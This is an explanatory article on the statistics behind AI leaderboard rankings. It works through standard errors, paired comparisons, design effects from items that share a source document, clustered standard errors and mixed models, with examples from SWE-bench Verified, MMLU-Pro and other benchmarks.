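# Multiple-membership models and the uncertainty of AI leaderboard rankings

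## What a leaderboard score and a rank estimate

An AI leaderboard is a table that ranks AI models by their scores on a benchmark, a set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Companies consult leaderboards when they choose an AI model, and developers cite them when they announce one. The order depends on a limited number of questions, so a different and equally good set might have produced a different order. How likely that is depends on the number of questions and on how the questions, and the models, are related. Several questions may come from one document, or one question from several, and many of the AI models in the table were developed from the same earlier models. A multiple-membership model is a statistical model for data in which one observation can belong to several groups at once.

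### Items, scores and the population behind them

An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. Usually an AI model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its score is the average over all items.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 items. Each comes from a problem report, or issue, that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark itself and describes the procedure in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*: the AI model receives the project's code and a description of the issue, edits the code, and then automated tests run on the result. The item counts as solved only if every test passes. (Strictly, an entry on this leaderboard is an AI model plus its scaffold, the software that hands it the task and carries out its commands.)

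Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, analysed a snapshot of this leaderboard from 27 February 2026. Two of its 173 entries shared the lead at 79.2% (396 of 500 items), and the next entry had 78.8% (394 items).

SWE-bench Verified has become a weaker test of coding ability. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited. It also found that every leading AI model it checked could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem text for some items, and it stopped publishing scores on the benchmark. Standard errors don't account for either issue. The benchmark is still convenient for showing how the arithmetic works, because its item-by-item results are public.

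If only the 500 items matter, a score of 79.2% is hardly an estimate of anything. A score of 396 items is higher than one of 394, and the only doubt left is whether the entry would give the same answers on a second run. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark "generalized accuracy". According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of that work, two AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

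Most readers of a leaderboard want something like generalized accuracy, since they need a coding assistant to fix new issues rather than 500 that developers fixed years ago. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the items as random draws from a large unseen population of questions, and the score as an estimate of the AI model's average over that population. On this view, a rank estimates the AI model's position when models are ordered by their population averages.

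One objection to treating benchmark items as a sample is that nobody drew them at random. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, accepts that items are in effect a sample from a much larger conceptual set, but adds that how they are chosen significantly affects the benchmark's validity. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) goes further, arguing that a ranking describes only the part of the population that the benchmark's construction kept. Seven of the ten benchmarks in Li's audit had excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have evaluated. SWE-bench Verified was also filtered, with experts reviewing 1,699 candidate problems to arrive at its 500. Those 500 can still be treated as a sample, but from the narrower population of issues that would have passed the same filter. This is the target population, the one to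 which a ranking claim is meant to extend.

### The standard error of a proportion

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would have over the whole population of items. Deriving it for a score made of ones and zeros takes three steps.

Start with one item. Suppose the AI model solves a share $p$ of the population, so that its result on a randomly drawn item is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The mean here is $p$, so the distance is $1-p$ when the result is 1 and $p$ when it is 0, and the variance is

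$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Now add up $n$ items. If they are independent, their variances simply add, which gives $np(1-p)$ for the total number solved. Finally, divide the total by $n$ to get the average. Dividing a quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, and the standard error is the square root of what remains:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Analysts don't know $p$, so they substitute the observed score. For the leaders on SWE-bench Verified, this gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.792 \times 0.208 / 500} = 0.018$, or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 75.6% to 82.8%. The third-place entry was 0.4 points behind, less than a quarter of a standard error. Reducing the standard error to 0.4 points would take more than 10,000 items.

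Adding the variances is valid only if the items are independent, which is doubtful when 500 items come from 12 projects. In such cases, analysts use clustered standard errors, which allow items from the same group to be correlated.

The 1.8 points also include a second source of noise, because an AI model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this "prediction noise" from the "data noise" that comes from the choice of questions. Repeated attempts average out prediction noise but don't reduce data noise. On a recent benchmark, data noise is much larger than prediction noise. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had seven current AI models attempt 100 coding tasks five times each in October 2026. The models' 95% intervals were ±0.4 to ±1.9 points for a rerun on the same tasks and ±3.3 to ±5.5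 points for a new set of tasks.

### Comparing two AI models on the same items

A ranking depends on the differences between scores. If two scores are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, so two entries with standard errors of 1.8 points each would have a difference with a standard error of about 2.6 points. But the scores on a leaderboard are not independent, because every AI model faces the same items. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy items, all the scores go up together and the differences between them may hardly change.

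Four items are enough to see this. In the invented results below, A scores 75%, and B and C both score 50%.

| Item | A | B | A − B | C | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A leads each rival by 25 points. A calculation from the separate scores gives both leads the same standard error, 38 points. A paired comparison works on the difference columns instead, item by item. The column for A and B is nearly constant, and its average has a standard error of 25 points. The column for A and C jumps between 1 and −1, and the standard error is 48 points. (Four items are of course far too few for any of these numbers to mean much.)

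What separates the two cases is covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive for A and B, which find the same items easy, and negative for A and C. Miller gives the general formula for the variance of a difference between two averages over $n$ shared items:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}.$$

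In practice the covariance is nearly always positive, so pairing makes comparisons more precise without requiring more data. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations (covariance rescaled to run from −1 to +1) of 0.3 to 0.7 between the item scores of leading AI models on popular benchmarks.

Two entries' results on the same items can be strongly correlated. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-bench Verified results retrieved on 30 July 2026, when the top two entries had solved 396 items each. Both had solved the same 378 items and failed the same 86, and each had solved 18 of the remaining 36. Their correlation is 0.78, which makes the standard error of their difference 1.2 points instead of the 2.6 it would be if their results were uncorrelated. Even with this smaller standard error, a gap of 0.4 points between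 a leader and the third-place entry would be only a third of a standard error if those two disagreed about as often.

The gain from pairing can be smaller for current AI models on newer tasks. In the tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, the two leaders were Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.7%, and their task scores correlated at 0.42. If the scores are treated as independent, the 3.6-point difference has a margin of about ±7.2 points. The paired interval, from −1.4 to +9.7, is narrower but still includes zero.

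### Fixed effects, random effects and variance components

A small equation shows why pairing works, and it is also the seed of the larger statistical models for overlapping data. Write the result of AI model $m$ on item $i$ as

$$y_{im} = \mu + \alpha_m + b_i + e_{im}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far AI model $m$ is above or below that average, and $b_i$ is how much easier or harder item $i$ is than a typical item. The remainder $e_{im}$ combines luck in the answer with any special strength or weakness of that AI model on that item. For results of 0 and 1, statisticians usually use the sum to model a transformed probability, which keeps predictions between 0 and 1. Subtracting B's result from A's on the same item cancels both $\mu$ and $b_i$.

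In an ordinary ranking, $\alpha_m$ is a fixed effect, an unknown quantity that the analyst estimates for its own sake, without assuming a distribution over the AI models. The easiness of a particular item, $b_i$, is rarely of interest in itself. Item 217 matters only as a stand-in for the items that could have been there instead, so the analyst treats its easiness as a random effect, an unknown deviation drawn from a distribution whose variance is to be estimated. The part of the variation in scores due to one kind of random effect is a variance component. For the two SWE-bench leaders of July 2026, the variance of a single result is 0.165 and the covariance between the two entries is 0.129. In this equation the entries share only item difficulty, so it accounts for 78% of the variation and the remainder for 22%.

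*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same division, treating items as random and the AI model as fixed. Averaging over more items therefore shrinks the item component but does not make one AI model representative of others.

AI models can be random effects as well. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as raters of learners' language, recommends treating them as random when the conclusion is about competent language models in general, and as fixed when it is about a specific set. This sounds odd if "random" has to mean randomly sampled, but Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, lists five conflicting definitions of fixed and random effects. Gelman gives the example of five medical treatments that turn out to belong to a larger family of possible treatments. In his framework,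 the estimates for the five stay the same, but the variance between them is now used to describe treatments that nobody has tried yet. Effects can be treated as random even when the data include every existing member of a group. *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, a response to Gelman, observes that analysts often think of all fifty US states as part of a larger hypothetical population when they want to find a general law. Similarly, a leaderboard that included every AI model on the market could still provide evidence about the next one.

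### What would change in a repetition

A standard error describes how much a number would vary if someone repeated the whole exercise. For a leaderboard, "repeated" could mean at least three things. Two entries from the February snapshot serve as an example: A is Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus, at 79.2%, and B is TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, at 78.8%.

If someone collects 500 new issues from the same 12 projects, "A beats B" means that A solves a larger share of the issues in those projects. This is a modest claim, and 500 issues are a fair amount of evidence for it.

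Suppose instead that the repetition uses new projects. Now "A beats B" means that A does better across Python projects of this kind, and if A's lead varies from project to project, the benchmark has only 12 projects from which to estimate it. The choice of projects seems to matter here. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) gave every project equal weight, whereas the ordinary score gives more weight to projects with more issues. A's lead of two items was too small to hold under this change, and the order reversed, with A falling to 76.8% and B only to 78.0%. B has not been shown to be better either, because the 95% intervals are wide and overlap almost entirely (69.0% to 83.3% for A, 69.4% to 84.6% for B).

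The last possibility is that the AI models change. "A beats B" then becomes a claim about groups of entries, such as "entries built on Claude models beat entries built on Doubao models", with A and B as one example each. Testing A and B on ten thousand more issues would add little evidence for that claim, because a single AI model from a family cannot show how much the family's members differ.

Two items share a source document when they are based on the same text or code repository, so an AI model that handles that material well will tend to get both right. Two AI models share ancestry when they have the same base weights, training data or teacher model. They tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so the second adds less information about AI models in general. Shared ancestry does not affect the standard error of a single AI model's score, but shared documents increase it, so the standard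 error of 1.8 points for SWE-bench Verified is probably too low.

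## Items written from the same document

Benchmark authors who have found a suitable text often write several questions about it. Ten such questions carry less information than ten questions about ten different texts. How much less depends on the number of questions per text and on how strongly the results are correlated. The simplest case is the one in which each item comes from exactly one source document. (Items that combine several documents need a more general treatment.)

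### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

Take a single AI model and write its result on item $i$ from document $d$ as

$$y_{id} = \mu + u_d + e_{id}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the AI model's average over the whole population, $u_d$ is how much better or worse it does on document $d$, and $e_{id}$ is whatever is left over for the individual item. Let $u_d$ have variance $\sigma_u^2$ and $e_{id}$ have variance $\sigma_e^2$, so that a single result has variance $\sigma^2 = \sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2$. Two items from the same document have $u_d$ in common and nothing else, so their covariance is $\sigma_u^2$. Dividing by the total variance gives the intraclass correlation, the correlation between two observations from the same group:

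$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0, it makes no difference which document an item came from. If $\rho$ is 1, the AI model gets either all of a document's items right or all of them wrong.

Now suppose there are $D$ documents with $k$ items each, so $n = Dk$. The variance of one document's total is the sum of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances (each pair of items counts twice), which comes to

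$$k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2 = k\sigma^2\,[1 + (k-1)\rho].$$

If the documents are independent of one another, the grand total has $D$ times this variance. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the score:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (k-1)\rho].$$

The fraction is the variance that $n$ independent items would give. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give an equally precise average.

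For example, if a benchmark has 400 questions, ten on each of 40 documents, and $\rho$ is 0.2, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$ and the effective sample size is $400/2.8$, or about 143. An AI model that scores 75% would have a standard error of 2.2 points if the questions were independent. Multiplying by the square root of 2.8 gives 3.6 points, and the 95% interval widens from about 71–79% to 68–82%.

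Writing more questions about the same documents increases the effective sample size only slightly. Going from ten to 20 questions per document raises it from 143 to 167, while adding 40 more documents with ten questions each would raise it to 286. As $k$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $D/\rho$, which is 200 for the original 40 documents.

Documents rarely have equal numbers of items. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* follows Kish and replaces $k$ with the average number of items per document, which works if the numbers are similar. The exact replacement is $\sum_d k_d^2/n$, where $k_d$ is the number of items from document $d$, which gives large documents much more influence. Suppose one of the 40 documents supplies 205 of the 400 questions and the others supply five each. The average is still ten, but the design effect is 22 instead of 2.8 because half of the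 score depends on a single document.

The effective sample size also depends on which statistic the analyst estimates. In an experiment with documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for a threshold at the median and about 621 for one at the 95th percentile. An effective sample size for an average score therefore does not apply to other statistics.

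### Correlations in real benchmarks

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect against real results. One benchmark was GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school maths problem, generated from a single template. The template corresponds to the source document. Qiu had a small open maths model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 from the full pool and recorded how much the score varied between draws.

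| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score | Same, when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

All four rows have 100 problems, and the ordinary interval has about the same width in each, but in the last row it misses the true score about half the time. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74 from a separate set of templates. With ten variants per template, the formula then gives a design effect of 7.7. Multiplying the ordinary standard error of about 3.4 points by the square root of 7.7 gives 9.4 points, close to the 9.2 in the table.

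Issues from the same project in SWE-bench Verified are far less alike than items from the same template. Across 129 public entries, Qiu found a median $\rho$ of 0.034. Even a $\rho$ this small gives a design effect of about 2.4, because the 500 issues come from only 12 projects, an average of 42 per project. That would raise the leaders' standard error from 1.8 to 2.8 points. The true design effect is higher still, because the projects are very unequal in size and only three of them have 40 or more issues. It also varies between entries, since $\rho$ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for the middle 90% of them.

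This correction applies to claims that extend to new projects, because its derivation treats the documents as draws from a large supply. For claims about new issues from the same 12 projects, differences between projects add no error, because the sample already includes every project. In Qiu's results for SWE-bench, the score varied slightly less when 40 tasks came from eight of the ten projects that were large enough than when 40 tasks were chosen at random. When the tasks came from only two projects, the score varied 25% more than with a random 40.

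The intraclass correlation is easy to get wrong. For *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 5,180 multiple-choice questions from 118 expert rules for maintaining industrial equipment, about 44 per rule. They report an intraclass correlation of 0.896, a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130. But their intervals with the rule as the unit of analysis were only 3.2 times as wide as their question-level intervals, which corresponds to a design effect of about 10, an intraclass correlation of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500.

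The smaller correction is more plausible. If the correlation were 0.9, an AI model would get most rules entirely right or entirely wrong, but this happened for only 7.3% of rule-model pairs. The 0.896 may be the reliability of a rule's average over 44 questions, a different quantity that sometimes has the same name and would be about that high if $\rho$ were 0.2. Either way, 5,180 is a large overstatement.

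### Clustered standard errors

The design effect requires an estimate of $\rho$ and is simplest when the documents are of equal size. Miller recommends a formula that needs neither. It starts from the square of the ordinary standard error and adds a correction computed directly from the results:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{d}\,\sum_{i \neq j} r_{id}\,r_{jd}.$$

Here $r_{id} = y_{id} - \bar{y}$ is the difference between the result on item $i$ of document $d$ and the average over all items. The product of two such differences is positive if both results are above the average or both are below it, and negative if they are on opposite sides. The inner sum runs over all pairs of distinct items within one document, and the outer sum runs over the documents. Pairs from different documents do not appear, because the formula treats documents as independent. The condition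 $i \neq j$ excludes the squared differences, which are already part of $SE^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ converts a total to an average, as before.

Suppose there are two documents with two questions each, and an AI model gets both questions on the first right and both on the second wrong. The average score is 0.5, and the ordinary standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/4} = 0.25$. Each score differs from the average by 0.5 or −0.5, and the two differences within a document have the same sign, so their product is 0.25. Counting each pair in both orders gives four products, which add up to 1. Dividing by $4^2$ gives 0.0625, so the clustered standard error is $\sqrt{0.0625 + 0.0625} = 0.35$. Two independent questions would give the same standard error, because the second question on each document adds no information.

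If results within a document are unrelated, the positive and negative products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. Miller calls the formula a sliding scale between these two cases and reports both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same maths problems in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied design effect |
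|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 3.5 |

The last column is the square of the ratio. Dividing the number of questions by it shows that DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones, while RACE-H's 3,498 give about as much as 2,900. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage, and DROP has about 16. The ten versions of an MGSM problem are far from interchangeable. If they were, the ratio would be $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, instead of 1.88.

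Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gives intervals for reading-comprehension benchmarks that do not allow for clustering, and Miller concludes that they are probably too narrow. All of these figures are for the score of one AI model. When two AI models are compared, some of the dependence cancels because both are tested on the same documents.

### Small benchmarks and few documents

Converting either standard error into an interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations follows a bell curve. The multiplier of 1.96 comes from that curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this works with fewer observations. They simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for AI models whose true accuracy they had set, then counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy.

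Even with independent questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and it did worse on smaller benchmarks. It fails for an AI model that answers every question correctly, because $p(1-p)$ is then zero and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, available in standard software, is a simple remedy for independent questions and came close to the intended 95% at every benchmark size.

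For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues gave each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the AI model's overall accuracy. On the small benchmarks, only a Bayesian method based on the same clustered structure reached its stated coverage; the ordinary and clustered intervals did not. The Bayesian method draws 10,000 candidate pairs of an overall accuracy and a value for how much clusters differ. It weights each pair by the probability, under that pair, of the observed number of right answers in every cluster, and computes the interval from the weighted accuracies.

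This comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the data came from the statistical model that it assumes. The method still did well when the authors repeated the test with other distributions of accuracy, but they always drew the strength of clustering from the distribution that the method assumes. The simulated clustering was also strong, with an average intraclass correlation of about 0.6. Most of the real values above are lower, so the clustered standard error may do less badly in practice than here.

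A large benchmark can have the same problem if it has few documents. The clustered formula uses the documents in the benchmark to estimate how much documents vary, and with only a handful it tends to underestimate this. With a single document it always gives a standard error of zero, because the pairs then cover the whole benchmark and the differences from the average add up to zero. Resampling whole documents with replacement, a common alternative, has the same weakness. When Qiu applied it to sets of 40 SWE-bench tasks, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 91% of the time with eight projects, 53% with two and never with one.

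Earlier leaderboard entries can supply the missing information. Qiu estimated $\rho$ from ten earlier entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard and used it to widen the ordinary intervals of the other 119. Coverage was then 94% to 95% on the sets with few projects, even those with only one, and using three earlier entries worked nearly as well as using ten. This is easy to do on leaderboards that publish item-by-item results. The method works for a typical entry, but the interval would still be too narrow for an AI model whose results vary unusually widely from project to project.

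### Groups that nobody has labelled

Clustering by document requires a record of which document each item came from, and many benchmarks have none. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, try to recover the groups from the wording of the items. They convert each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Items from the same document should have similar embeddings.

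They use the Hopkins statistic to check whether the items form groups at all. It compares two sets of distances. The first set is the distance from each item in a random sample to its nearest neighbour among the other items. The second is the distance to the nearest item from each of the same number of artificial points, scattered evenly over the space. The statistic is the sum of the second set divided by the sum of both sets. If the items are spread evenly, the two sums are about equal and the result is near 0.5. If the items are bunched, they are close to each other and far from most of the artificial points, so the result approaches 1.

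All 15 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks in the study had values above 0.6. The world history questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had the highest, at 0.90. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had 0.71, and GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, had 0.65. These numbers are weak evidence of dependence. Questions on one subject occupy only part of the space of possible texts, so a value somewhat above 0.5 is expected even if no two questions share a source. The statistic is also calculated without the AI models' answers, and similar questions don't necessarily produce correlated results.

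The second stage does use the answers. Llewellyn and colleagues treat the number of clusters as unknown. For each possible number, an algorithm groups the items with the most similar embeddings, and the statistical model gives each cluster a single success rate. The model gives more weight to numbers of clusters that fit the observed results better, and the overall score is the plain average of the cluster rates. In the data, two small language models each made 25 attempts at every prompt in four sets from Garak, a tool that scans language models for security weaknesses.

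The authors conclude that treating every prompt as independent overcounts the independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. This factor is the number of prompts divided by the number of clusters, so it counts each cluster as one observation, which is correct only if $\rho$ is 1 within clusters. For clusters of equal size, it is the largest design effect the grouping could produce, and the real one may be much smaller.

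The clusters seem to capture something real, since clustering reduced the average error in predicting held-out results from the rest by 4% to 73%. It is less clear that the method yields a better score or interval.

Giving each cluster the same weight changes the quantity that the score estimates. Imagine a benchmark with 50 near-identical items that an AI model solves 90% of the time and ten unrelated items that it solves 30% of the time. The average over items is 80%, and the average over the 11 clusters is 35%. Both are valid, but the first describes a population of items like those in the benchmark, and the second describes one in which every topic is equally common. On one of the Garak sets, the rate for one language model fell from 31% to 20% with hand-labelled clusters. The two figures estimate different quantities, so the lower one is not simply a correction of the higher one.

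A bigger concern is that the corrected intervals were narrower than the naive ones in all eight combinations of prompt set and language model. They should be wider if there are fewer independent samples than the naive method assumes. On the same Garak set, the naive interval ran from 22% to 40% and the corrected one from 24% to 28%.

The cause is the assumption that all prompts in a cluster share one success rate. With ten prompts in a cluster and 25 attempts at each, the statistical model estimates that single rate very precisely from 250 attempts. It doesn't account for differences between prompts in the same cluster, or for the possibility that another benchmark would have contained other clusters. Llewellyn and colleagues also ran a version with all prompts in a single cluster. By the logic of the design effect, this is the case of greatest dependence and should give the widest interval,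 but the interval ran from 31% to 31%. These intervals mostly measure how much the result would change if the same language model attempted the same prompts again. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest allowing success rates to vary within clusters, but that alone would not account for new clusters.

A safer approach would be to use the embedding clusters as substitute labels in Miller's formula. Even then, a correlation within clusters would not prove that the items share a source. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, a set of competition problems without source labels, grouped by subject and difficulty. The intraclass correlation was 0.40, and the design effect correctly predicted how much scores varied when each draw included only some of the groups. But when every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, the ordinary intervals contained the true score 99% of the time and needed no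 widening. Embedding clusters may often be topics of this kind, and correcting for them would make the standard error too large if a new version of the benchmark would keep the same mix.

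## Which part of the dependence affects a comparison

Pairing removes the difficulty of shared items and documents from a comparison, so clustering by document usually matters less for a comparison than for a single score. The exception is when some documents suit one AI model better than another.

### What cancels and what remains

For a single AI model, one term was enough to describe how well it did on a document. With several AI models, that term splits into two parts: the document's difficulty for all of them, and the model-by-source interaction. The interaction is the extent to which one AI model does better or worse on a document's items than its overall ability and the document's difficulty predict. If item $i$ comes from document $d$, the result of AI model $m$ is

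$$y_{im} = \mu + \alpha_m + u_d + b_i + g_{md} + e_{im}.$$

From here on, $u_d$ stands only for the part that all AI models share, and $b_i$ is how much easier or harder the item is than others from the same document. The interaction is $g_{md}$, and $e_{im}$ is the remaining noise. Subtracting B's result from A's on the same item gives:

| Term | In A's result | In B's result | In the difference |
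|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | $\mu$ | $\mu$ | 0 |
| AI model | $\alpha_A$ | $\alpha_B$ | $\alpha_A - \alpha_B$ |
| Document difficulty | $u_d$ | $u_d$ | 0 |
| Item difficulty | $b_i$ | $b_i$ | 0 |
| Model-by-source interaction | $g_{Ad}$ | $g_{Bd}$ | $g_{Ad} - g_{Bd}$ |
| Noise | $e_{iA}$ | $e_{iB}$ | $e_{iA} - e_{iB}$ |

The first remaining term, $\alpha_A - \alpha_B$, is what the ranking is meant to show. The noise is different for every item, so it averages out as items are added. The interaction is the same for all items from one document, and it is the only term in this equation that would correlate two differences from the same document.

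Interactions can be large even when the overall scores are almost equal. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, describe two AI models with 70 billion parameters that were seven correct answers apart on 5,761 items. One was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at a type of logic puzzle. (The groups here are tasks rather than documents, but the algebra is the same.)

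Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that shared effects cancel out of a comparison only if the AI models face the same conditions with the same weights. If A and B answer items from different documents, for example, $u_d$ stays in the difference. Many leaderboards are missing some results. In the main dataset that Hardy and colleagues analysed, only nine of 54 AI models had results on all nine benchmarks.

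The second condition is that the effects are additive, which is only approximately true of percentages. Suppose A has the same advantage over B on every document when measured in log-odds, a transformation of probability that statistical models of right and wrong answers usually use. If that advantage is 0.5, A leads by 12 percentage points on a document where B solves half the items, but by only 2 points where B solves 95%. Document difficulty cancels completely in log-odds, but partly remains in percentages as an interaction, because there is little room for a gap on very easy or very hard documents.

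### The same benchmark for a score and for a comparison

Let the interactions have variance $\sigma_g^2$ and the noise variance $\sigma_e^2$, and suppose that A's interactions are unrelated to B's. A single difference then has variance $2\sigma_g^2 + 2\sigma_e^2$, and two differences from the same document have covariance $2\sigma_g^2$. With $D$ documents and $n$ items in total, equally divided, the variance of the average difference is

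$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}_A - \bar{y}_B) = \frac{2\sigma_g^2}{D} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n}.$$

This is the design effect formula again, except that the correlation is now the one between differences, $\sigma_g^2/(\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2)$.

The earlier benchmark has 400 items, ten from each of 40 documents, and an AI model scores 75% on it. Suppose the difference between two AI models' scores on an item has a variance of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.03 between items from the same document.

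| | Score of one AI model | Difference between two |
|---|---|---|
| Variance per item | 0.1875 | 0.2 |
| Correlation within a document | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Standard error if items were independent | 2.2 points | 2.24 points |
| Design effect | 2.8 | 1.27 |
| Standard error allowing for documents | 3.6 points | 2.52 points |

Clustering increases the standard error of one AI model's score by 67%. It increases the standard error of the difference between two AI models' scores by only 13%, because nearly all the variation between documents is shared. For one AI model, the variance between documents is $0.2 \times 0.1875 = 0.0375$. The interaction between AI model and document accounts for only 0.003 of this (half of $0.03 \times 0.2$), and the other 92% cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the two AI models had answered items from two separate sets of 40 documents, nothing would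 have cancelled, and the standard error of the difference would have been about 5.1 points.

As with a single score, adding questions about the same documents can reduce the standard error only to a limit. The term $2\sigma_g^2/D$ keeps it above 1.2 points however large $n$ becomes.

Other kinds of interaction set a similar limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studied benchmarks on which a language model judges the answers. A judge that is equally strict with every AI model doesn't affect the ranking, but one that favours a particular model does, and adding items doesn't remove the effect of that favouritism. In the study by Hardy and colleagues, the interaction was between AI models and scaffolds. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects lasting differences between AI models. On a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks and two scaffolds,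 reliability was 0.148, and an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised it only to 0.153.

### Six AI models on 1,497 shared questions

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses a mixed model, which has both fixed and random effects, to compare more than two AI models at once. Mandujano Reyes sampled 1,497 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, in proportion to the size of each subject, and used the published answers of six small open models from the Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. The models are weak by current standards, but their scores, from 23.8% to 29.1%, are close enough for the choice of method to matter.

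In the mixed model, the AI models are fixed effects, while subjects and questions within subjects are random effects. Subjects therefore correspond to the source documents above. Mandujano Reyes fitted the model first without the random effect for questions and then with it, and also made ordinary paired comparisons.

| Analysis | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|
| Mixed model, subjects only | 1.57 points |
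| Mixed model, subjects and questions | 1.30 points |
| Paired comparison of the top and bottom AI models | 1.28 points |

Without an effect for questions, the mixed model treats the difficulty of each question as noise that is independent for each AI model. The standard error of a difference between two AI models is then almost as large as if they had answered different questions, which would give 1.61 points for the top and bottom pair. With an effect for questions, their difficulty cancels and the standard error falls to 1.30 points, a single pooled figure for all pairs. The direct paired comparisons give each pair its own standard error, ranging from 1.13 to 1.40 points with an average of 1.30.

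Six AI models form 15 pairs, and in the paired comparisons five of the differences were significant at the usual 5% level. This means that a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time between equally good AI models. With 15 tests, some will probably be significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good AI models, which form six pairs, and found at least one significant difference in 19% of the runs. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced this rate to 4%.

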